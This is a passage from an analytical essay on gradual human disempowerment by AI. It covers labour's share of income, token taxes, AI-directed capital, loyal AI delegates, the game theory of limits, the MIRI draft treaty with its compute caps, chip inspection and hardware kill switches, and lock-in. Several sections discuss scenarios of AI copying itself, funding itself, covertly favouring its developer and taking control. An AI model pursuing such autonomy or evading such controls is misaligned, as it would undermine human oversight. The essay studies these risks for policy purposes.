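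Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, so it still needs its people's work. No oil state shows what a rich democracy would do if it hardly needed that work. AI could also be worse than oil because it doesn't run out. But oil states sell mostly to foreigners, while many AI-run businesses would need local customers with money to spend. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could trade energy, land and computing power among themselves. The comparison with oil states is a good reason to strengthen democratic institutions before automation goes much further, but it doesn't show that governments will inevitably abandon people they no longer need.

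### Labour's share of US income

US workers received 53.0% of nonfarm business output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. (The Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gave a lower figure for the previous quarter, but the agency has since revised its data.) The share matters for people's influence because it roughly measures how much businesses have to pay for labor, which people can withhold.

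Most of the decline in workers' share of U.S. national income happened before AI could have caused it. The share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. McGeever, in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, attributes the long decline to workers' weaker bargaining power, technological change and globalisation, and says it is unclear how much AI has to do with recent layoffs. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI.

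US workers have not become poorer. Over the past year, their hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.1%. Pay also lagged behind output in Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when real wages stagnated as output per worker grew rapidly. Wages eventually recovered because factories needed workers, but fully automated businesses would not need them. The US figures would be better evidence about AI's effects if labour's share of income were falling fastest in the industries that use AI most.

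### Making human work last longer

Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that help people work rather than agents that replace them. A small business might train a model on its own records and its owner's judgement, giving it an advantage that a large AI company couldn't easily copy. They don't expect people to stay competitive forever, but a few extra years would give people time to buy stakes in the AI economy and pass laws while employers and governments still need them.

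Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that trying to make people more productive with AI would do much to preserve their influence. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt argues that companies already have huge incentives to do this, so extra effort would add little. It might also speed up AI development and so shorten the period in which people remain economically important. Greenblatt also thinks that freely available models would struggle to compete with those of big AI companies, and that releasing very capable ones would be dangerous because people could use them to make bioweapons.

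Laine replied in the comments that technology is less predictable than this. He estimated that the race towards AI agents is about 50% due to culture and past choices, and argued that computer interfaces would be much worse today if Steve Jobs had never lived. Particular products may well depend on particular people, but customers' demand for agents has been strong enough to move even Bengio's project towards building one, which supports Greenblatt's side.

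### How a token tax would work

Governments usually tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose a country taxes wages at 40% and profits at 20%. It collects $32 of every $100 of income if workers earn $60 of it, but $26 if they earn $30. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a model of public finances in the European Union, finds that automation worsens budget deficits in this way when it lowers workers' share of income, even though output and wages rise in the main scenario.

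Irwin and colleagues propose taxing the tokens that AI models process. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that sold $1 worth of tokens would pay 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the money, so Greece or Argentina could earn revenue from models running elsewhere. Small AI companies would be exempt.

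An AI company could cut its tax bill by reporting too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues therefore want the cloud provider that runs the model to check the count in up to three stages:

1. The provider estimates the number of tokens without access to the model's inner workings.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model.
3. If that also fails, the AI company must show auditors how the model produced its answers.

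Nobody has yet made the first two stages work reliably, partly because models produce reasoning that customers never see. For now the tax would rely on the third stage, which companies are likely to resist because it exposes their trade secrets. Some companies, such as Google, also run their own models on their own cloud, so they would be checking themselves. A business could avoid the checks by running a free model on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest that an international register of advanced chips might help close this gap.

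They prefer their proposal to a tax on computation, which would halve if a company learned to do the same work with half as much computing. But a percentage tax on tokens has much the same weakness. If the saving cut the price of the tokens from $1 to 50 cents, a 10% tax would fall from 10 cents to 5. A fixed charge per token would avoid this.

A larger problem is that the tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would be a business customer, so the tokens it used would apparently be exempt. The tax might raise money from people who chat with AI at home but do little to make employers keep their workers.

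*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a study of the United Kingdom, also looks at which taxes would reach the profits from automation. In its simulation, competition drives down the profits from owning robots, and the lasting profits go to whoever owns the AI. If a British company earns £10 million before paying £9 million to license a foreign company's AI, the licence fee counts as a cost, so corporation tax applies only to the remaining £1 million. A tax on robots would also miss the £9 million, but a levy on AI companies' revenue would reach it. More competition between AI companies would shrink the fee, which would help customers but leave the government less to tax.

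### From taxpayer to dependant

A successful tax on AI would also make governments more dependent on AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine write that the intelligence curse will be taking hold when this figure looks more like the share oil states get from oil, about 75% in Saudi Arabia. So a tax meant to protect people could produce one of the warning signs of the curse.

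Redistribution also makes people more dependent on the state, as Kulveit and colleagues warned. Suppose a woman earns a salary and pays $10,000 a year in tax. If she and her coworkers strike, the government loses tax revenue. Now suppose AI does her job and the government pays her $30,000 a year. She can no longer strike, and the government can pressure her by threatening to stop the payments.

Drago and Laine suggest ways to make such payments harder to withhold. A public fund could own part of highly automated companies and be required to pay out a set percentage to citizens, or a constitution could require the government to meet everyone's basic needs. Equal payments to everyone would make it hard to punish one protester. But a government that didn't need its people could still cut everyone's payments or amend the constitution.

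A state could take away private wealth too. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, imagines a state at war seizing the factories of rich people who have no army and do no useful work. The same AI systems would run the factories the next day, so the state would lose nothing by taking them. Shares may still be safer than benefits in peacetime, because seizing shares means breaking property law and alarming other owners. Neither shares nor benefits are secure for long unless people also keep some political power.

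### Ninety per cent of the capital

Even if governments respect property, people's share of it may shrink. Suppose people direct 90% of an economy's capital, worth $90 billion, and it grows by 3% a year. AI systems direct the other 10%, which grows by 8% a year because they invest better. (To direct capital here means to decide how to use it. The legal owner may still be a person.) The two amounts are equal after

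ln(9) / ln(1.08 / 1.03) ≈ 46 years

| Year | Capital people direct | Capital AI systems direct | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 billion | $10 billion | 90% |
| 10 | $121 billion | $22 billion | 85% |
| 25 | $188 billion | $68 billion | 73% |
| 46 | $351 billion | $345 billion | 50% |
| 100 | $1.7 trillion | $22 trillion | 7% |

After a century, people direct 19 times as much capital as they did at the start, but only 7% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this comfortable kind of disempowerment "relative."

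A yearly levy on the capital that AI systems direct could hold the shares constant. To cut that capital's growth from 8% to 3% a year, the rate would have to be 1 − 1.03/1.08, or about 4.6%. If people invested the proceeds themselves, about 4.2% would be enough. A 4.6% levy would take more than 60% of the first year's gain. If AI-directed capital grew by 20% a year, it would equal the capital people direct after about 14 years without a levy, and holding the shares constant would require a levy of about 14%.

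In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that under full automation, a steeply progressive tax on capital may be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, and that it would have to be global because countries could otherwise compete to attract capital with lower taxes. Trammell also points out that the best returns increasingly come from private companies, especially AI startups, in which ordinary savers often cannot invest directly.

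The different growth rates are an assumption, and Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives an argument against it. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone's capital grows at the same rate and each person's share stays about the same. But if people earn 8% by letting AI make all their investment decisions, they would keep ownership of their capital while AI systems controlled all of it immediately, rather than after 46 years.

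### What happened to the landowners

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge disputes the common expectation that humanity will live off its capital, much as aristocrats once lived off their land. Millidge argues that Europe's aristocrats had nearly all the capital and most of the political power when the Industrial Revolution began, yet lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, sometimes peacefully.

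The growth came from factories and railways, while the aristocrats' wealth was in land. They could have sold land to invest in industry, but nobody could buy a stake in every promising new business, and many industrialists grew rich by reinvesting their own profits. Landowners also knew what land was worth for farming but not for factories, so they charged too little rent to capture most of the gains. People investing in AI-run businesses could make the same mistakes in industries they understand even less.

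Small losses would add up. If people lost 1% of their share of the economy to AI systems in each round of investment, they would lose half of it in 69 rounds. That would take 69 years if a round lasts a year, but less than six years if it lasts a month. Millidge thinks the real losses would be much larger, because established owners probably capture less than half the value of a fast-growing economy.

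Owners might lose control long before they lose their shares, since managers know far more about a company than its owners do. This problem is the hardest to solve with a better investment strategy, because an investor who owns a little of everything has the least time to watch any one company.

Critics have challenged both the history and the conclusion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter points out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Another replies that this counts only the families that survived revolutions and land reform. A stronger objection is that the aristocrats' managers and workers had interests of their own. If people owned completely loyal AI systems as capable as any others, they could probably keep most of their capital. Keeping it would then depend on solving the alignment problem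 without making AI systems much less capable or more expensive.

One commenter questions whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad, since people might come to think that AI systems deserve a share of the future, much as their children do. Another replies that the AI systems might not care about people in the same way.

Millidge expects living standards to rise during this transition, which could take decades or centuries, and expects people's political influence to outlast their economic influence. But to keep control, people would have to prevent AI systems from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves independently. Companies could still use agents for short tasks. Millidge sees little economic reason to build more independent agents, but a commenter objects that an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who can't. Experience with self-funding agents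 suggests that some developers will build them anyway.

### A delegate for everyone

Greenblatt thinks most of the problem would go away if everyone had a capable AI delegate that was loyal to them. It could invest their savings as skilfully as a rich person's adviser, warn them when shareholders were losing control of a company, and explain how a new law might weaken elections. Drago and Laine also favour training AI closely on each user's judgement. This AI would earn money for its user, and the government would tax the user's income instead of the AI's activities.

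An AI company could build a delegate that quietly favoured the company. To prevent this, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let other firms modify their models in depth, much as some countries require telephone companies to open their networks to competitors. Users could then choose among delegates from many firms without the developer having to publish its model. A separate layer of protection would still have to stop the models from helping with bioweapons.

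Greenblatt's other suggestion is to make people more aware of what AI can do, through frequent releases and public demonstrations, so that they negotiate while they still have power. These are quick guesses, which Greenblatt wrote down in about an hour and a half. Greenblatt also doubts that gradual disempowerment would affect all of humanity, and thinks it more plausible that a small group of people would gain most of the power.

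Commenters on *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* raise several problems with giving everyone an AI delegate. Until delegates are very capable, a person with one would still be outmatched by a corporation with its own AI and a team of lawyers. By the time delegates are capable enough to close that gap, the person may already have lost their job and bargaining power to AI. Delegates could also be unequal. One commenter imagines being represented by GPT-4 while the government runs tens of thousands of copies of a stronger model. Someone would also have to pay for everyone's delegate, and a government that paid could insist that the delegates put its laws first.

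Another commenter replies that powerful groups such as politicians, companies and courts want different things, so if several of them have strong models, some will need ordinary people as allies. This is a reason to introduce delegates early, while people still have votes, savings and work to bargain with, because a delegate can help someone use these well but can do little for someone who has none of them.

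Delegates could also weaken the influence they are supposed to protect. A voter who always follows a delegate's advice has formal authority over the vote but little real influence on it. Voters would keep more control over the decision if they consulted delegates from two developers and thought harder when the delegates disagreed.

### Courts and parliaments that can keep up

Political rights protect people only if institutions can enforce them in time. Suppose a court takes a year to rule on a new regulation, and AI lets a government agency issue one every week. By the time the court strikes down the first, another 51 may have followed. Drago and Laine therefore want courts and legislatures to work faster, so that the executive isn't the only branch that can keep pace.

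AI could help by searching evidence and drafting documents, but a judge who signs 50 AI-written rulings a day has the same problem as the owners who approve every trade. Another option is to slow the executive down by requiring a court or parliament to approve some kinds of regulation before they take effect. That would protect people from hasty decisions but could be harmful in an emergency, so the rule would need narrow exceptions.

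Drago and Laine also suggest using AI to help voters and politicians understand each other. A politician could ask detailed questions about what a population thinks, based on thousands of long interviews instead of a short opinion poll. An early tool called Talk to the City collects opinions this way. Voters could use AI to trace which companies had lobbied for a bill and what they wanted to change. Both uses give people better information, but politicians who ask an AI what voters think may stop meeting voters.

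More direct democracy would not necessarily help. Kulveit and colleagues warn that giving voters closer control of the state would also expose it more to changes in culture, and AI may increasingly shape what voters read and believe. The result of a referendum held after months of AI-written campaigning might reflect the quality of the campaign more than what people want.

Drago and Laine also recommend some familiar reforms, such as limiting the influence of money on elections, fighting corruption and making the civil service more competent. These would be worth having even if AI never replaced most workers, but they are hard to pass because many of the politicians who would have to vote for them owe their seats to the existing rules.

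## Keeping limits in force against competition and over time

A parliament that sets limits on AI cannot stop a later parliament from repealing them, and the later parliament may also face a rival country that has grown richer without such limits. Whether a limit lasts depends partly on what rivals do and partly on how well the institutions that support it hold up over decades.

### Two countries and one limit

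Suppose two countries each decide whether to keep a limit on AI, such as a rule reserving certain business and military decisions for people. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Country B keeps the limit | Country B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A keeps the limit** | 10 each | A 4, B 15 |
| **Country A drops it** | A 15, B 4 | 8 each |

Each country does better by dropping the limit, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and get 8, when they could have had 10 by keeping it. Salib and Goldstein describe the same prisoner's dilemma between people and AI systems. When two companies face it, their government can impose the limit on both, but no government has that authority over two countries.

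A shared danger can change the result. Suppose each country that drops the limit has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Dropping the limit alone is then worth 0.6 × 15 = 9, less than the 10 each country gets if both keep it. But if the other country has already dropped the limit, keeping it is worth 2.4 and dropping it is worth about 2.9. Each country therefore keeps the limit only if it expects the other to. If the chance of disaster is below a third, the situation is still a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above a half, each country keeps the limit whatever the other does.

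If a country gives up little by keeping the limit, a much smaller risk of disaster is enough to persuade it to do so. For example, if the payoff from dropping the limit alone were 10.5 instead of 15, a 5% chance of disaster would persuade a country to keep the limit as long as its rival did.

Countries can also keep a limit even if they face no shared danger, as long as each can see what the other is doing. Suppose a country that secretly drops the limit gets a payoff of 15 a year until its rival notices and drops it too, after which both get 8. If a payoff next year is worth 90% as much as the same payoff this year, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays secret for more than about three years. This assumes the rival can still respond. If one year of secret work gave a country an unbeatable lead, getting caught later would not matter.

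These conditions suit a treaty on the most dangerous AI systems better than rules about delegating everyday decisions to AI. A company that lets an AI choose its suppliers creates almost no risk of disaster, outsiders can't easily see that it has done so, and competitors that refuse to do the same may lose customers.

### Why limits may only buy time

Kulveit and colleagues expect that limits on AI's influence, such as mandatory human oversight, restrictions on what AI may own, and taxes on AI revenue, will mostly serve as stopgaps. These limits often sacrifice something valuable, and the more they sacrifice, the more a company gains by getting around them. They also work poorly unless most countries adopt them. If only some do, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies.

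The second reason is especially serious for limits that slow growth. A limit that lowers a country's output by 5% but doesn't affect its growth rate leaves it 5% behind an otherwise identical rival. A limit that cuts annual growth from 4% to 3% leaves the country with half the rival's output after about 72 years.

The first reason is less decisive, because some costly rules last. Rich countries have banned child labour for generations, although some employers could profit from it. Governments can also reduce the gain from evading limits on AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employing a person brings payroll taxes, a minimum wage and safety rules, while using an AI system brings few equivalent costs. Narrowing that gap would make it cheaper for a company to keep people in charge.

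A stopgap is still valuable if people use the time to find something better, and Kulveit and colleagues think limits could be an important step towards that. But their hardest point to answer is that the limits need international coordination, which a treaty would have to provide.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Miotti and Wasil drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a much more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

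They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Their treaty would therefore start with these two countries, which would form its Executive Council and press all other countries to join. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the rules.

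The main limits apply to the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that already exists | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computation used in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, also treats the amount of computation as a first filter for finding risky models. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the leading ones in 2025, took about three times as many.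 People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

### Counting chips

Inspectors can enforce these limits because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Each country would have 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to declare anything. At full capacity, 16 H100s would perform 10²² calculations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

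Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft therefore also relies on sales records, protection for whistleblowers, and tracking new chips from the factory.

Once inspectors find the chips, they would also need to check how they are used, because the same chips can run a permitted model or train a banned one. Inspectors could measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and repeat some of the declared work to see if they get the same result. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would allow people to run a model but largely prevent them from training one, because training needs much more communication between chips. Chips that could report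 reliably on their own use might take another two to five years to develop.

The treaty also restricts research. The number of calculations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, training that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. A group with 16 undeclared chips could then do in a week what the treaty now bans. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that makes general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and would interview researchers to check compliance. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 such researchers.

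If a country broke the rules, others would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites as precedents. Threatening China or the United States would be far more dangerous, since both have nuclear weapons. For those two countries, the treaty would have to rely mostly on their own fear of superintelligence.

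The inspection rules have a similar weakness. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council ordering a special inspection, but the order requires every member's consent. As long as the United States and China are the only members, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious, but it would not prove a violation.

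### What the critics say

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain why nuclear agreements are a hopeful but imperfect model. One treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

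The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by measuring chips and electricity instead of a model's intentions. But inspectors can learn less about a model's abilities from a chip count than about a warhead from a neutron count, and chip counts become less informative as training methods improve. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. They think it may be too early for binding limits and that countries should start by sharing information.

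Waiting also carries a risk, because the draft depends on existing models being fairly safe to use. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running these models would do little to bring superintelligence closer. That assumption looks weaker now that METR has found that AI is speeding up development at Anthropic. If existing models can help design much better ones, inspectors will have to check what each model is working on as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks would be more invasive.

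The treaty would also give governments new powers to monitor data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away, the treaty would bring decades of surveillance and delay useful technology for a much smaller reduction in risk.

Even under a successful treaty, companies could hand over hiring, lending and investment decisions to permitted models, so the treaty would do more to prevent a takeover than to prevent gradual disempowerment.

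### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government has adopted anything close to the MIRI draft. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The American name for the talks is a little misleading. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government's statement calls them an "AI Dialogue".

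Scher and colleagues list hotlines among the steps governments could take immediately, so the warning channel is a start, but it needs rules that do not exist yet. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said the US and China would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country was a likely example. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that current relations allow.

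US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described somewhat broader aims, including sharing good practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Without a text, it will be hard to say what would violate the agreement.

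Trump also said that month that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two countries have begun to discuss the shared danger but have done little to make cheating easier to detect.

### A century at 1% a year

Treaties often end, even when they have no end date. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles had none, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members, but North Korea left it and built nuclear weapons.

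If a rule has the same chance *r* of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A rule that looks secure to the people who pass it can therefore be unlikely to last into their great-grandchildren's lifetimes. A treaty is even less likely to last if any one of several countries can end it. If either of two countries can end a treaty, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so every year, the treaty has only a 13% chance of lasting a century.

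The yearly risk that a rule will fail is rarely known or constant. Suppose a rule is equally likely to be sturdy, with a yearly risk of 0.1%, or fragile, with a yearly risk of 2%. It has about a 52% chance of lasting a century, and if it does, there is an 87% chance that it is sturdy. A long record is therefore some evidence that a rule will last, but AI may change the conditions that kept the rule in place, such as a government's need for its citizens' work.

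### How AI could make rules last

Human institutions have trouble getting their yearly risk of change as low as 0.01%, because founders die, successors reinterpret their wishes, officials disobey and rivals invade. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all the work people can could remove most of these causes of change. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that persists for a very long time.

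First, computers can copy information exactly and repair damaged copies. Suppose an institution stores its rules on several computers, each with a 1% chance of corruption every year, and restores any damaged copy to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03%. With five, it is about 0.001%, which would give the rules a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years. As with multiple AI checkers, a shared flaw would undo much of this protection.

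New situations require interpretation, so an exact text is not enough. In hard cases, the institution could consult an AI system that understands what the founders wanted, or perhaps a detailed simulation of the founders' minds. It could also staff itself with AI systems that share its goals, don't age and can be restored from an earlier copy if their goals start to change. It would then not have to win over each new generation of officials, as a human government does.

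Finally, the institution would have to be safe from outsiders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could survive for millions, perhaps trillions, of years if most of the world's economic and military power backed it. They argue only that this is technically possible, not that it is likely. People would also have to solve the alignment problem first, because AI staff with slightly wrong goals would preserve the wrong thing just as reliably.

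The idea is still controversial. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century may be the most important in history. He calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later provided much of the missing analysis for stable institutions, but wrote less about how rival powers would come to agree on one.

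Using AI to preserve limits on AI would also be risky, because the systems enforcing the limits would need enough power to defeat anyone who wanted to change the limits, including a majority of the people they were supposed to protect.

### The case against permanent limits

A permanent limit would keep depriving people of things they want, such as new medicines. Suppose lifting a limit today would carry a 10% chance of losing everything, and each year of delay would reduce the value of the future by 0.5%. Waiting another year is then worthwhile only if research during that year reduces the chance of disaster by at least about half a percentage point. A limit could easily be worth keeping for decades, until research slowed or most of the danger was gone.

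The people who set a limit may also be wrong. If European governments in 1750 had been able to make their laws permanent, they would have preserved slavery and kept women from voting. Few people today would trust any earlier generation with that power, and later generations may feel the same about ours. Technical rules become outdated even faster, and MIRI expects to revise the thresholds in its draft, which are guesses.

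Some AI systems may also turn out to have morally important interests, for example if they can suffer. A permanent ban on AI property or legal personhood would then be an injustice that nobody could correct, whether or not AI rights would make people safer. This uncertainty is a reason for governments to set dates for reviewing the evidence, but it doesn't require them to grant rights now, since rights might be hard to take back. Developers could also keep copies of retired models, so that a later decision in the models' favour could still benefit them.

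The argument for making a limit permanent is that repealing it could be an irreversible mistake. Opponents can try to repeal it every year, and its supporters have to win every time, because if AI systems take control after a single repeal, people may be unable to restore the limit.

### What should expire

An expiry date makes people reconsider a rule, but it also means the rule lapses if they can't agree. Suppose a limit on AI expires every three years unless a parliament renews it, and each renewal has a 95% chance of passing. After 33 votes over a century, the limit has an 18% chance of still being in force, about half that of a rule with a 1% chance of ending each year. It would be safer to keep limits in force until they are repealed and have permissions for AI systems expire unless renewed. For example, a hospital could let an AI agent buy its supplies for a year, after which staff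 would take over again unless the board voted to continue.

The MIRI draft mostly follows this approach. The treaty has no end date, members review it every three years, and the United States and China must both agree to any amendment. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large groups of AI chips.

Its emergency rule is less well designed. If the head of the technical body urgently lowers a training threshold, the change lapses after 30 days unless every member of the Executive Council approves it. Either country could therefore block a stricter limit by doing nothing. As training becomes more efficient, an unchanged threshold allows more capable models each year, so a deadlock weakens the treaty. The treaty could avoid this by lowering the threshold automatically each year unless both countries agreed to keep it.

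### Loosening limits in stages

Governments could also relax a limit gradually, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the treaty's ban, including a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, broad agreement that its methods work, and a single internationally monitored project to build more advanced AI. These conditions are better than a fixed date because nobody knows how long alignment research will take. But "broad agreement" is vague, and companies that would profit from lifting the ban could fund researchers who say the condition has been met.

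Loosening oversight in stages works best where mistakes are frequent enough to measure and small enough to survive. By the same arithmetic as in Utah's acne pilot, showing that an AI makes serious mistakes in fewer than one in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without any. A prescribing service could collect that many, but nobody can measure the risk of a superintelligent system taking over by building 30,000 of them. Evidence about such systems would have to come from weaker models and from understanding how the systems work, and either could mislead. A schedule for loosening oversight also needs a rule for tightening it, such as going back to reviewing every case after two serious mistakes.

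### Permission that can be taken back

A grant of authority is reversible only if someone can actually withdraw it. Scher and colleagues describe two ways to build this into hardware. Chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences, so a country that left the treaty would soon be unable to use its chips. Alternatively, the United States and China could each install a switch that permanently disables the other's large data centres.

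Unlike a promise to stop, automatic expiry would work even if the owner of the chips wanted to keep going. But it would also let each country threaten, during a dispute over trade or Taiwan, to withhold licences from chips that run the other's hospitals and power grid. To reduce this danger, the countries could exempt a small reserve of chips for essential services, or let licences run for several months to allow time to negotiate.

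The longer people rely on a system, the harder it becomes to let its permission expire. If a city lets an AI run its water supply for two years at a time, refusing the first renewal might mean calling back engineers who left recently. By the tenth renewal, many of them would have retired. The city could make each renewal depend on a trial week without AI, like the one suggested for ministries. If its engineers couldn't run the supply that week, the city would have to shorten the next permission and hire more people, even though the AI had done nothing wrong.
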